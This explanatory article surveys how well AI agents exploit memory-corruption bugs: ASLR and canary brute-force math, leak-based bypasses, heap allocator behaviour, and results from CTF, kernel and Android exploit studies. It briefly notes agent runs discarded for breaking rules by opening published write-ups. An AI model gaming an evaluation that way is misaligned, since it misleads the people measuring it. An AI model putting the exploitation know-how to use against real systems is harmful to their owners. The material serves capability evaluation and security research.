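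Some systems have had fewer than 28 random bits. zolutal's blog post *ASLRn't* shows that Linux kernels from version 5.18 onward aligned libraries of 2 MB or more to 2 MB boundaries on several common filesystems, which removed nine random bits and left 19. The C library had grown past 2 MB on some distributions, so the change affected the code that attackers most like to reuse. Ubuntu's developers have since committed a change that raises the number of random bits. At the 2004 pace, a solver can make about 546,000 tries in an hour. Against a program that picks a new layout for each connection, that gives a 0.2% chance of success with 28 bits and about 65% with 19.

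Guessing all 56 bits of the canary at once is infeasible, but an attacker can sometimes guess them one byte at a time. This can work when a server handles each connection in a child process that inherits the parent's canary. An overflow that overwrites only one byte of the canary leaves the others intact, so the child crashes only if the guess for that byte is wrong. The seven unknown bytes then take at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 tries, or about 900 on average. Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll estimate that this takes no more than a second, and *Protecting the stack with PACed canaries* (2019) points out that it doesn't require a leak. The method fails if the server starts the program again for each connection. It also fails with most string functions, because they add a zero byte at the end of whatever they copy.

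The type of server also determines how many tries it takes to guess both secrets. If both change after every crash, the attacker has to get both right in the same try, out of 2^56 × 2^28 = 2^84 combinations. If both stay fixed, the attacker can find the canary first and then the library's address, so the tries for each are added instead of multiplied.

### Why one leak is enough

A leaked address makes the search unnecessary. Suppose that in a library's file, function A is 300,000 bytes from the start and function B is 500,000. If the running program reveals that A is at address X, the library starts at X − 300,000 and B is at X + 200,000. That one reply gives the solver all 28 random bits, so the attack takes one try instead of millions. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes this as a general weakness of coarse-grained ASLR, the kind that moves whole regions.

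The leaked address has to belong to the right region, because the system moves the program, the libraries and the stack separately. With PIE, a solver who knows where the library is may still need a second leak to use the program's own code. But memory in one region often holds addresses from another. For example, Shacham and colleagues cite a method that locates the library from a return address on the stack.

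Shuffling the functions inside each library would make a single leak less useful. Shacham and colleagues looked for a way to do this each time a program starts, but found no design that kept function calls fast and let programs share one copy of a library in memory.

An exploit can be a fixed string of bytes when ASLR is off, but one that uses a leak to get past ASLR has to send an input that makes the program reveal an address, read the reply, do the subtraction and build a second input from the result. All of this has to happen during one run, so the program must not crash on the first input.

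A leaked canary works the same way, since the solver only has to copy the value into the second input. A newer defense, the shadow stack, doesn't rely on a secret value. The processor keeps a protected second copy of each return address and stops the program if the two copies don't match. When Depuydt and colleagues wrote about it in 2024, programs on Linux still had to opt in.

### The Ricerca study, category by category

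Fujiwara and colleagues took their 28 challenges from 11 public competitions held after both models' training cutoffs, so the models were unlikely to have seen the programs or any write-ups. Each vulnerable program ran as a network service in its own container, with a randomly generated flag. The agent worked in a separate container and could reach the program only over the network.

Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6) and Codex CLI (with GPT-5.3) received identical instructions for their three one-hour attempts. Two evaluators read the logs of the failed runs independently, then discussed any disagreements. They discarded runs that broke the rules, for example by opening a published write-up.

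The table gives the number of challenges in which each agent reached each stage in at least one attempt, listing Claude Code first and Codex CLI second. "Userland" means ordinary programs that run outside the operating system's kernel. In a virtual machine escape, the solver breaks out of a simulated computer into the one that hosts it.

| Category | Challenges | Found the bug | Triggered it | Leaked an address | Built a primitive | Captured the flag |
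|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Userland, other than heap | 10 | 10 / 10 | 9 / 10 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 9 |
| Userland, heap | 7 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 2 |
| Kernel | 6 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| JavaScript engine | 3 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Virtual machine escape | 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| **Total** | 28 | 27 / 26 | 26 / 26 | 15 / 18 | 12 / 19 | 11 / 16 |

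The poster labels the heap row as a subset of the userland row, but the columns add up to their totals, including the 28 challenges, only if the two rows are separate. The userland row must therefore cover stack bugs and any other userland bugs that don't involve the heap. Together, the two rows cover 17 challenges in ordinary userland programs, of which Claude Code solved seven and Codex CLI 11.

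Claude Code and Codex CLI each triggered the bug in 26 challenges. Claude Code then leaked an address in 15 of them (58%) and solved 11 of those 15 (73%). Codex CLI leaked an address in 18 (69%) and solved 16 of those 18 (89%).

Leak rates varied sharply by category. Claude Code leaked an address in all nine non-heap userland challenges where it had triggered the bug, and Codex CLI did so in nine of ten. Almost all the failures were in the other four categories, where Claude Code leaked an address in six of 17 triggered challenges (35%) and Codex CLI in nine of 16 (56%). Claude Code failed to get a leak in five heap challenges, more than in any other category.

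This makes it hard to attribute the failures to randomized addresses alone. ASLR applies to ordinary programs whether the bug is on the stack or the heap, so if ASLR alone had stopped the agents, they should have struggled in the first row too. The results fit better with the view that some bugs make it much harder to extract an address, and that agents fail on these bugs because ASLR requires them to extract one. However, the poster doesn't list which defenses each challenge used, and the non-heap programs may have had weaker settings.

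Codex CLI's one extra primitive comes from the heap row, where it built a primitive in four challenges but leaked an address in only three. This can happen because some writes locate their target by its distance from a known object and don't need an absolute address.

The evaluators marked stages only for failed runs, so solved challenges may have counted automatically as passing every stage. If so, a solve that never needed a leak would still count as a successful leak. This would overstate the agents' ability to leak addresses and raise the 73% and 89% somewhat.

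### Skipped stages and self-inflicted damage

Fujiwara and colleagues found two main patterns in the failed runs. In one, the agent tried to go straight from the bug to the final goal, and their example is the QuickJS run described earlier. This mistake is hard to correct because adding the leak to a nearly finished exploit may require the agent to use the bug differently, or use it twice.

In the other pattern, the agent triggered the bug correctly, but this damaged the program and made the agent's later steps fail. An allocator often stores its own records inside freed blocks, including a list of available blocks. In one heap challenge with a use-after-free, a second thread of the program wrote encrypted data over those records when the agent, Claude Code, triggered the bug. Every later request for memory then used the corrupted list, so Claude Code's attempts to leak a heap address and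 build a write primitive both failed. It didn't recognise the cause and kept retrying the same approach.

The second pattern is harder for an agent to detect. Skipping a leak causes a crash at a meaningless address, which at least points to the missing leak. A corrupted allocator may not cause a crash until much later, in correct code. To catch the corruption, an agent would have to inspect the allocator's records in a debugger right after triggering the bug, before anything seems to have gone wrong. The researchers suggest giving agents a way to do this at each stage.

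The retries resemble a weakness the same team had seen in reverse engineering. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues ran three agents on 24 CTF reverse engineering tasks and identified four weaknesses from the failure logs, including "plan persistence" and too much trust in what the agent had observed. These two would help explain why an agent keeps working from a heap layout that no longer exists.

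Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *POMA*, studied the same part of the process with newer models and a stricter measure of progress. They tested DeepSeek-v4-flash, Qwen-3.6-plus, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 on 55 pwn challenges. A deliberately minimal harness gave every model the same tools and budget, and counted progress only if evidence from the target program confirmed it. In one group of 157 runs, 114 got no further than sending input, with no confirmed effect on the target. Another 32 produced output that looked like a leaked address but had not been verified, ten failed earlier, and one captured the flag.

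That success rate of under 1% is weak evidence of what current agents can do in pwn. The harness left out the expert instructions and planning aids that full agents have, and some of the 114 runs may have achieved more than could be confirmed from the logs. But the 32 unverified leaks are a reason to treat stage counts with caution. Output that resembles an address may come from the wrong region or a previous run, and a grader who accepted it would record a leak that the solver could not use. This may partly explain why leaks rarely led to flags in this study but often did in the Ricerca study, where experts judged the stages.

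Zhang and colleagues also examined 447 revisions that models made to failed exploits. Of these, 34 (7.6%) moved the confirmed progress forward, 380 (85%) left it unchanged, 32 (7.2%) set it back, and one moved it both forward and back. In a separate test with only nine trials per condition, models located the origin of the error eight times with a structured report on it, compared with four times with ordinary error messages. Even with the structured report, they produced the exact fix only three times. The researchers propose that the harness record every address, the run it came from and whether it is still valid, so that the model doesn't have to track this through a long conversation.

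They suggest the repairs may be poor because public write-ups show the finished exploit and leave out the failed attempts and debugging that led to it. Training data drawn from these write-ups would contain many good plans but few examples of recovering from errors. They did not test this hypothesis.

Weaker models failed in related ways. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of four open-weight models from 2025 on 12 private challenges, each built around a particular primitive or a way past a defense. With ten attempts of 15 minutes, Llama 4 Maverick and Meta's own Code World Model solved one challenge each, while Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b solved two each. All the solved challenges were easy. Meta lists trouble with multi-step exploits among the main causes of failure, along with too little use of debuggers, which led the models to guess. Guessing a 28-bit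 address is very unlikely to succeed within 15 minutes.

### Whether ASLR and PIE held

Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that ASLR and PIE "remain effective barriers against LLM-driven exploitation", even with more time. When they raised the time limit from 60 to 120 minutes on the challenges each agent had failed, Claude Code's total rose from 11 to 16 of the 28 challenges (57%), and Codex CLI's from 16 to 23 (82%).

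The stage counts show that at least five of Codex CLI's seven new solves were challenges where it had previously failed to leak an address. After the first round, it had 12 unsolved challenges and had leaked an address in only two of them. It hadn't triggered the bug in another two, so even if it went on to solve both of those, at least three of the new solves were challenges where it had triggered the bug but not leaked an address. Claude Code had leaked an address in four of its 17 failures, so the same reasoning shows only that at least one of its new solves came from a challenge without an earlier leak.

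The additional hour may not have produced these solves. The researchers re-ran only the failures, so the agents got new attempts as well as more time. An agent that solves a challenge in one attempt out of five will fail three attempts in a row about half the time. If it then gets three more attempts under the same time limit, it will solve the challenge about half the time. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to run another group of new attempts with the original 60-minute limit.

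The distinction matters less for the claim about barriers, though, because the agents got past the defenses in several challenges where they had first failed, whether they needed another hour or another try. The results support the weaker conclusion that ASLR and PIE made exploits harder for these two agents and probably stopped them on the hardest heap and kernel challenges, which remained unsolved.

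A second experiment also supports the weaker conclusion. For eight of the hardest challenges, the researchers gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts. Across both agents, the success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%, and the agents solved five more challenges. Because the researchers had picked challenges with very low success rates, some improvement was likely even without the logs, but chance alone probably doesn't account for a rise this large. An agent can't get the addresses for a new run from old logs, but it can learn which approaches failed and where the useful data lies relative to a known point. This information was evidently much of what the agents had been missing.

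The most direct way to measure what the defenses contribute is to switch them off, which neither experiment did. Wang and colleagues did this for real software in ExploitGym. With standard defenses on, Claude Opus 4.6, which the Ricerca study also used, went from 12 userland exploits to none, while the stronger Claude Mythos Preview went from 107 to 25. How well the defenses work therefore depends heavily on the model, and both models in the Ricerca study are now old. In November, *Aftershock* (2026) reported that agents had found working exploits on Android despite kernel address randomization and several other production defenses.

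## Stack overflows and heap bugs compared

In the stage counts from Fujiwara and colleagues, Claude Code solved none of the seven heap challenges but seven of the ten other userland challenges. Codex CLI solved two of the heap challenges and nine of the others. The heap challenges were clearly harder for these two agents, but it is less certain that heap bugs are harder in general or for newer models.

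### How an allocator hands out memory

When a program requests heap memory, the allocator looks for a free block of a suitable size and takes fresh space only if none fits. On most Linux systems, the allocator is part of the GNU C Library (glibc). It keeps lists of freed blocks grouped by size and, for small blocks, usually reuses the most recently freed block of the right size. It stores its records in the same memory as the program's data, with each block's size just before the block and the links of the free lists inside the freed blocks.

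Suppose a program stores a 64-byte record for each user. It deletes one record and returns the block to the allocator, but keeps a reference to it, which is a use-after-free bug. The user then submits a 64-byte note, and the program follows the old reference. The result depends on what happened before the note arrived:

| Before the note arrived, the program … | The note goes into … | The old reference leads to … |
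|---|---|---|
| freed the record | the record's old block | the note |
| freed the record, then another block of the same size | the other block | remains of the deleted record |
| freed the record, then requested a block of the same size for a log entry | a different block | the log entry |

The program treats the user's text as a record only in the first case. If records contain the address of a function to call, the user then controls that address. In the other two cases, the user gains nothing from the same bug and note, and the program may not even crash.

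The effect of a heap overflow also depends on which blocks the program requested and freed earlier. Bytes written past the end of a block land in the next one, which may contain another object, unused space or the allocator's records. Before triggering either kind of bug, a solver often has to make the program request and free blocks in a particular order, so that something useful is in the right place.

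A stack frame is much more predictable than the heap because the compiler fixes its layout. In the toy program without a canary, the return address is always 72 bytes from the start of the buffer, whatever the user did earlier. A solver can work out this distance from the machine code or measure it once in a debugger. The distance between two heap blocks can depend on every memory request since the program started.

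A simple single-threaded program will usually produce the same heap layout if it receives the same inputs, apart from the random starting address. A solver can therefore study the layout locally and reproduce it on the server. This is harder when several threads use the heap at once, and harder still in the Linux kernel, where all processes share one heap and disturb its layout, as Wang and colleagues point out in ExploitGym.

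### Why old write-ups stop working

An attacker who corrupts the allocator's records can change which memory it treats as free. To prevent this, glibc's developers have added integrity checks, which compare related records and stop the program if they don't match. Each new check can break a family of known exploits, so a heap write-up may apply only to certain versions of the allocator. Write-ups for basic stack overflows stay applicable for longer because stack frames have changed much less.

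The allocator has changed a lot recently. In *Ubuntu 24.04 到 26.04 堆攻击变化总结*, a Chinese-language summary of changes to heap exploitation, the CTF player RocketDev (2026) counted 85 patches since glibc 2.39, the version in Ubuntu 24.04. Version 2.42 added several checks. Version 2.43, which *GNU Tools Weekly News Week 22* (2026) lists as released in January, removed fastbins, a set of free lists that many older write-ups rely on. It also lets the allocator's main cache hold 16 freed blocks of each size, up from 7. An old solution that relies on the eighth freed block going elsewhere will now leave it in the cache, and the mistake may only show up several steps later.

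RocketDev says all but one of the changes make exploitation harder. Version 2.44 followed on 25 July, and Coopersmith (2026) forwarded the announcement in *The GNU C Library version 2.44 is now available, fixes 3 CVEs*. According to the release notes, future versions may align small blocks differently, which could change heap layouts again.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that ran into this problem in kernelCTF, Google's contest for Linux kernel exploits. The agent tried two published ways to refill a freed block, but the kernel now keeps those kinds of objects in separate pools from the target. The researchers write that the agent "cannot tell whether a primitive fits until it encounters an error", whereas a trained expert can rule out the mismatch in advance. The agent made progress after a human explained the allocator's state and suggested a suitable kind of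 object. This is a single case, and the hint supplied both the missing information and part of the solution.

### Earlier tests of stack and heap challenges

The first study to separate the two kinds of challenge included very few heap bugs. For *PwnGPT*, Peng, Ye and colleagues (ACL 2025) collected 19 public pwn challenges and tested models with and without a three-module framework. The analysis module decompiles the program, lists its defenses and selects the functions that seem to matter. The generation module asks the model for an exploit in a fixed format. The verification module runs the exploit, gives the model any error message and asks for a revision.

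The table shows the number of successes for the two OpenAI models, first from the decompiled code alone and then with PwnGPT. In a format string bug, the program uses the user's text as a template for printing, which can reveal or change memory. In an integer overflow, the result of a calculation is too large for its variable to hold.

| Bug type | Challenges | GPT-4o: alone / with PwnGPT | o1-preview: alone / with PwnGPT |
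|---|---|---|---|
| Stack overflow | 10 | 2 / 5 | 3 / 7 |
| Format string | 5 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 3 |
| Integer overflow | 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Heap | 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| **Total** | 19 | 4 / 7 (21.1% / 36.8%) | 5 / 11 (26.3% / 57.9%) |

Two Alibaba models also failed both heap challenges, one a use-after-free and the other a heap overflow. In a separate test, experts gave the models the information needed to plan each exploit. The best model, o1-preview, produced a workable plan for 14 of the 19 challenges, but no model did so for a heap challenge. This suggests the models would have failed the heap challenges even if they had found the bugs.

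The scoring probably made the gap look larger. Peng and colleagues had five experts judge whether each exploit was workable, rather than requiring a flag, and told them to ignore certain mistakes, including wrong distances on the stack. An exploit with the wrong distance would fail in a real contest, so some of the stack successes may not have solved the challenge. Nine of the ten stack challenges also had neither a canary nor PIE.

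The framework gave the models no debugger to inspect the heap. With Alibaba's qwen-plus, the verification module made three of 30 failed exploits executable, but it never turned an unworkable plan into a workable one. The researchers concluded that models did not understand how a computer manages memory, and they planned to add an environment for inspecting the stack and heap. But a model that can't see the heap may fail even if it understands allocators well, so this experiment can't show whether the failures came from poor understanding or the lack of a debugger.

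Meta tested four open-weight models from 2025 on new challenges instead of public ones. The challenges come from 12 private templates, of which five are easy, five medium and two hard. Each template can produce many variants with different stack, heap and global memory layouts, so a memorized address or distance is little help. With ten attempts per challenge, each model solved only one or two challenges, all of them easy.

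Meta says one of the main causes of failure was that the agents couldn't develop techniques beyond widely documented ones. This would be a particular problem in heap challenges where the allocator is newer than the documented techniques. However, Meta doesn't separate stack from heap results, and the agents had only Bash and Python shells, so the scores are better evidence of weak exploitation in general than of a specific weakness with heaps.

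### What zero out of seven rules out

Claude Code's score of zero doesn't mean that it could never solve a heap challenge. If its true solve rate on similar challenges is p, the chance of failing seven in a row is (1 − p)^7. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

The result therefore rules out solve rates above about 35%, with 95% confidence. An agent that solves one heap challenge in five would fail all seven about 21% of the time. Codex CLI's two solves out of seven are compatible with a rate as high as 66%. These rates are for up to three one-hour attempts per challenge, so the success rate per attempt could be lower. For the two heap challenges in PwnGPT, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 78%, which is too high to tell us much about what those models could do.

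The difference between categories is better supported than the heap score itself. If the 17 userland challenges had been equally hard for Claude Code, there would be only a 0.6% chance that all seven of its solves fell outside the heap group. For Codex CLI, the same assumption gives a 1.8% chance of a split at least as uneven as the real one. The two results are not independent, because both agents attempted the same challenges. The heap challenges may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to the heap, and the study reports no human solve times that could reveal this.

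Codex CLI probably did better on heap challenges when the researchers gave it new attempts with a two-hour limit. It solved seven more challenges. Only seven of its earlier failures were outside the heap category, and those included the hardest kernel challenges, which it still didn't solve. At least one of the new solves must therefore have been a heap challenge, which would bring its heap total to at least three out of seven.

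Macaulay and colleagues concluded instead, from live contests held around the same time, that models reliably solve most standard heap challenges. They don't give counts by bug type, however, and contest results pool many attempts. If a single attempt has a 10% chance of solving a challenge, 30 independent attempts have a 96% chance of at least one success. A heap challenge can therefore be solved quickly in a contest even if any one agent usually fails.

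The word "standard" may explain some of the disagreement too. A challenge built around a familiar bug and an older allocator is much easier to match to a write-up than one with encrypted data and competing threads, like the failed challenge described earlier. The contest evidence is a good reason to doubt that heap challenges as a whole are still beyond models, but it is weaker evidence that a single agent can solve them reliably.

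Newer models may have closed much of the gap between stack and heap bugs. GPT-6 Astra's perfect average on Irregular's short exploitation tasks is some evidence of this, although Irregular doesn't separate the two kinds of bug.

### Why heap challenges might be harder

Hidden state best explains the failures in the Ricerca study. Most of the heap failures came after the agent had triggered the bug, when a solver has to know what the allocator has done with the affected blocks. In the challenge with the corrupted free list, Claude Code did not detect that the heap had changed. The kernelCTF agent also lacked information about the allocator, and it made progress once it had that information.

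Fujiwara and colleagues argue that hidden runtime state matters more than the type of bug, and in their presentation they even say that bug types "do not matter". Their view can be reconciled with the heap results if heap bugs are harder mainly because they involve more hidden state. A heap challenge with a simple, repeatable layout should then be fairly easy, and a stack challenge that depends on unpredictable runtime values should be hard.

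The kernel results don't fit this explanation well. The kernel's heap is less predictable than an ordinary program's, yet Claude Code solved three of the six kernel challenges and the other agent solved four. Some of these challenges may have used bugs that didn't require control of the heap, and the sample is small. If the six kernel and seven heap challenges had been equally hard for Claude Code, there would still have been about a 7% chance that all three of its solves were in the kernel group.

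A general shortage of heap write-ups is a less convincing explanation for the failures. Macaulay and colleagues describe standard stack and heap challenges as the most thoroughly documented in pwn. The two heap challenges in PwnGPT came from public collections, and the researchers gathered write-ups along with them, but every model failed both. Models may instead have too few write-ups that match the allocator used in a given challenge. This probably matters more for newer challenges than for those in the Ricerca study, which came from contests between September 2025 and March 2026. glibc 2.43, which removed fastbins, came out near the end of that period, so that change can't explain most of the failures.

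Heap exploits also tend to need more steps. A solver may have to arrange several blocks, trigger the bug, leak a heap address, leak a library address and then build a write primitive. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, an exploit with three steps works 51% of the time and one with six steps works 26% of the time. Models could therefore score much lower on heap challenges than on stack challenges even if no single step were unusually difficult.

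Claude Code failed at the leak in five of the six heap challenges where it had triggered the bug, so the stage counts don't fit a steady failure rate across steps. But one recorded stage can contain several steps. Leaking a heap address, for example, may require arranging blocks first. Extra steps also change the heap and create more hidden state, so the two explanations overlap. To separate them, researchers could show agents the allocator's state after every action while keeping the bug and the number of steps the same.

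### Newer results by type of bug

No 2026 evaluation appears to break its results down by heap technique. The closest is *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark that sorts bugs in real software into six families. Each of its 100 tasks gives the agent a vulnerable program and its patched version, both without source code. The agent must exploit the vulnerable program to read a flag, and the researchers check the logs to rule out shortcuts. In the main test, they built the programs without the full set of standard defenses.

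| Bug family | Tasks | Exploited by Codex (GPT-5.6) | Exploited by Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside an object's bounds | 40 | 4 | 3 |
| Access outside an object's lifetime | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| Access through an invalid pointer | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Invalid freeing of memory | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Use of uninitialized memory | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Confusion about an object's type | 6 | 0 | 0 |

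Codex exploited 30% of the lifetime family, which includes use-after-free bugs, and 10% of the bounds family. The Ricerca results would suggest the opposite, but the bounds family includes both stack and heap overflows, so this doesn't compare stack bugs with heap bugs. Claude Code did slightly better on bounds bugs, exploiting 7.5% of them and 5% of lifetime bugs. Codex triggered all ten bugs that involve invalid freeing but exploited only one, so bugs involving freed memory evidently vary a great deal in difficulty.

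The labels also describe the initial bug, not what the solver eventually does with it. In GnuPG, a real-world encryption program, Claude Code began with a use-after-free that only read from freed memory. It tracked the memory block through its release and reuse, and found a later operation that it could turn into a controlled write. The older agents struggled with this kind of state tracking.

In Apache Arrow, a data-processing library, all three agents tested caused the same kind of crash, and they differed mainly in what they could do with the heap afterward. Claude Code concluded that the bug allowed only reading memory. The open-weight Kimi K3 found memory corruption but no useful object to overwrite. Codex rearranged the data to turn the bug into a limited heap overwrite, then captured the flag.

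Wijayadi and colleagues then rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, adding canaries, PIE and other standard defenses. Codex still triggered the bug in 15 but exploited only two. Random variation between runs and some test service failures contributed to the drop, so the defenses may not account for all of it. In one program, the canary blocked a stack overflow that Codex had exploited before. Both exploits that still worked corrupted memory outside the stack, where canaries offer no protection. A stack frame's fixed layout makes an overflow easier to exploit, but it also lets the compiler put a defense in a known place.

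## Kernel exploitation challenges

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware, divides memory among programs and restricts what each program may do. Ordinary programs run with limited privileges and use system calls to request services from the kernel, such as opening a file. In a kernel challenge, the solver can already run an ordinary program and tries to gain full control of the machine, an attack called local privilege escalation. On Linux, this means becoming root, the administrator account, and the flag is usually in a file that only root can read. A malicious phone app could use the same kind of attack to take over the whole phone.

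### How the kernel differs from an ordinary program

Memory corruption in the kernel may crash the whole machine, whereas in an ordinary program it leads the operating system to stop only that program. After a kernel crash, the solver has to wait for a restart, and any addresses leaked before the crash are useless because the kernel has a new memory layout.

Because every process shares the kernel's heap, a network message or a background task can also take a block that the solver needed.

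Timing matters because a modern processor runs several tasks at once. Many kernel bugs are race conditions, which occur only when two operations overlap in a particular way, sometimes for less than a millionth of a second. A solver can keep repeating the operations until they overlap, but only if a miss does no damage. Suppose each try wins the race with probability p = 0.001. If misses are harmless, 5,000 tries succeed 99.3% of the time. If a miss crashes the machine with probability q = 0.01, the chance of winning before a crash is

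p / (p + (1 − p)q) ≈ 0.09

A crash rate of just 1% per miss therefore turns a nearly certain success into a 9% chance.

Kernels have their own versions of the defenses in ordinary programs, and some extra ones that limit what a program can ask the kernel to do:

| Defense | What it does |
|---|---|
| KASLR (kernel address space layout randomization) | Loads the kernel at a random address each time the machine starts |
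| SMEP, or PXN on Arm processors | Stops the processor from running an ordinary program's code with kernel privileges |
| SMAP, or PAN on Arm processors | Stops the kernel from reading or writing an ordinary program's memory, except at points its developers have approved |
| CFI (control-flow integrity) | Checks that a function pointer leads to a function of the expected type before the kernel calls it |
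| Heap hardening | Keeps different kinds of objects in separate pools and checks the allocator's records for damage |
| seccomp | Limits which system calls a program can make |
| SELinux | Enforces rules about what each program may access, which can restrict even root |

KASLR has far less randomness than ASLR in ordinary programs. On a typical 64-bit PC, the kernel has roughly 500 possible positions, compared with 268 million for a library. But a wrong guess is likely to crash the machine, and the kernel's position changes at each restart. If each restart takes a minute, guessing correctly takes about eight hours on average, and an administrator would probably notice hundreds of crashes.

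### Why a kernel puzzle can be easier than a heap puzzle

Despite these difficulties, both Ricerca agents did better on the six kernel challenges (Claude Code solved three and Codex CLI solved four) than on heap challenges in ordinary programs. Fujiwara and colleagues call the kernel category "surprisingly tractable" but don't explain why.

One likely reason is that the solver has more control in a kernel challenge. A typical heap challenge offers a short menu over a network connection, with options such as creating, editing and deleting a note, and the solver can arrange the heap only through those operations. In a kernel challenge, the solver writes a program that runs on the target machine. That program can make many different system calls in any order, create kernel objects of many sizes, and use the results to decide what to do next within the same run.

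The final step can also be simpler, because the kernel records each process's user identity as ordinary data. A solver able to write to the right address can become root without redirecting execution.

Organisers of kernel challenges also often put the bug in a short driver, a piece of code that extends the kernel, so the solver doesn't have to search the rest. The surrounding kernel is standard, public software that many write-ups describe, and organisers can turn off some of its defenses.

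The stage counts fit the idea that solvers have more control. Both agents solved every kernel challenge in which they leaked an address, which wasn't true of the heap challenges. However, weaker defenses in the kernel challenges could also explain this difference.

Six challenges are also too few for a precise score. Claude Code solved three, which is compatible with any true solve rate from 12% to 88%.

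Kernel challenges also vary widely in difficulty, from a simple bug in a short driver to a race condition deep in the kernel's own code. At DiceCTF's 2026 qualifiers, the one pwn challenge that language models failed to solve was a Linux kernel problem.

### kernelCTF: real kernels with a flag

In Google's kernelCTF contest, entrants exploit real vulnerabilities in Linux kernels that organisations use, rather than bugs planted for the contest. They have to find a new vulnerability or pick one that is already public, then write an exploit that reads the flag on Google's server. The contest replaced part of an older reward program, which stopped accepting Linux kernel vulnerabilities on 14 June 2023, according to Google's *kCTF VRP Setup*.

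Google pays for successful entries. Under early rules, when the main target ran Linux 6.1, the base reward for that target was $21,337. An exploit earned another $10,000 if it worked in at least 90% of runs, $20,000 if the vulnerability was new, and $20,000 if it didn't need unprivileged user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives ordinary users access to more kernel code. The maximum was $71,337. A separate target had experimental heap defenses, and Google accepted only exploits that clearly bypassed them and worked at least 70% of the time.

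The reliability requirements make kernelCTF stricter than an ordinary competition, where one successful run is enough. The early rules were more lenient in one way, because an entrant could ask Google for the kernel's randomized address and still receive the base reward, though not the reliability bonus. A kernelCTF flag alone therefore doesn't prove that the exploit got past KASLR.

kernelCTF also can't produce a solve rate. Entrants choose their own bugs and submit only their successes, so there is no fixed set of challenges to divide by. The rules do require entrants to publish their exploits with a detailed explanation before Google pays them, which adds to the write-ups that future models can learn from.

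### Where an agent needed an expert

It can also be hard to tell from a winning entry how much of the work an AI did. Linux Magazine's *AI Helped Develop a Linux Exploit* describes a researcher at the security firm STAR Labs who used AI to help find a kernel bug and to write the exploit faster, but it doesn't measure how much the researcher and the AI each contributed. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, an October 2026 paper from Arizona State University, gives a clearer account of how a team and an agent shared the work on a kernelCTF entry that won $10,000.

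The team used Claude Opus 4.6 for its kernel work. With help from language models, the team found around 200 different crashes in Linux, and more than 20 of the bugs have received official vulnerability numbers so far. The winning bug was a race condition in the code that combines several network connections into one. If a user added a connection at the wrong moment, the kernel could free a message, then use it and free it a second time. The bug had remained in the kernel for over four years despite code review and constant automated testing.

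The agent did well at finding and explaining the bug. It identified related functions in two distant parts of the networking code, and the team focused an automated testing tool on them. When the tool produced a crash, the agent worked out the cause from the crash report and wrote a program that confirmed it. This took several hours and many failed attempts, but no human effort.

The agent had more trouble with exploitation, even though the team had given it a collection of public and private techniques. A heap-hardening check detected the second free immediately and killed the process before the agent could reuse the freed block. The agent tried for two days to get around the check and failed. A human expert then read the code and realised that an unrelated networking feature could delay the second free, leaving time to reuse the block. The expert also helped the agent choose an object to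 put in the block. The agent then finished the exploit on a modern Linux system with KASLR, SMEP, SMAP and heap hardening switched on.

The agent had not connected two unrelated parts of a codebase with more than 30 million lines. A puzzle built around a short driver rarely requires this, which may be why the same model solved half of the Ricerca kernel challenges without help. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.6 had a near-0% success rate at autonomous exploit development in internal evaluations. Those evaluations covered more than kernels, but they are another reason to think the puzzle score overstated what this model could do with real software.

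The Arizona State team concludes that complex vulnerabilities in a hardened Linux kernel still require human expertise at critical steps. This conclusion is based mostly on this one exploit and one model, and the paper focuses mainly on finding vulnerabilities rather than exploiting them.

In an apparent counterexample, the security company Calif reported earlier in 2026 that Claude had written a complete remote exploit for the kernel of FreeBSD, another Unix-like operating system. The Arizona State researchers discount this result because FreeBSD has neither stack canaries nor KASLR by default. They argue that an attacker who can corrupt memory there needs little else.

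This objection is reasonable, because without KASLR the agent could skip the address leak, the stage where the Ricerca agents most often failed. But the FreeBSD attack was harder in one way, because it worked over a network and the attacker couldn't run a program on the target to prepare the kernel's memory. The exploit is good evidence that a model could complete a long attack on a real kernel, but weak evidence that it could do the same to a kernel with modern defenses.

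### Seventeen Android exploits without expert help

A month later, *Aftershock* provided much stronger evidence about hardened kernels. Shehada and Qian of the University of California, Riverside, tested whether an agent could turn public Linux fixes into exploits for Android, whose kernel is based on Linux. A fix shows where the bug was, and Android phones may stay vulnerable for months after the fix comes out.

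The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, with a limit of $1,250 per bug. For each bug, it received the fix, the kernel's source code and a virtual Android device on which it had root access for debugging. It had no exploitation advice or web search. It first had to trigger the bug from an ordinary app, then turn it into an exploit.

The finished exploit had to work on a separate device that the agent couldn't inspect. It had to start as an ordinary app, become root, disable SELinux enforcement and read a newly generated secret. KASLR, PAN, PXN, CFI, seccomp and SELinux were all active. A second model checked whether each successful exploit had used the assigned bug.

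The researchers began with every Linux vulnerability that received an official number between January 2024 and September 2026, and narrowed the list in stages:

| Stage | Bugs remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Published Linux vulnerabilities | 10,301 | – |
| In code that an Android app might reach | 1,233 | 12.0% |
| Might corrupt memory or reveal kernel data | 612 | 49.6% |
| Present and apparently reachable in a particular Android kernel | 152 | 24.8% |
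| Triggered by the agent from an ordinary app | 38 | 25.0% |
| Exploited, with independent verification | 17 | 44.7% |

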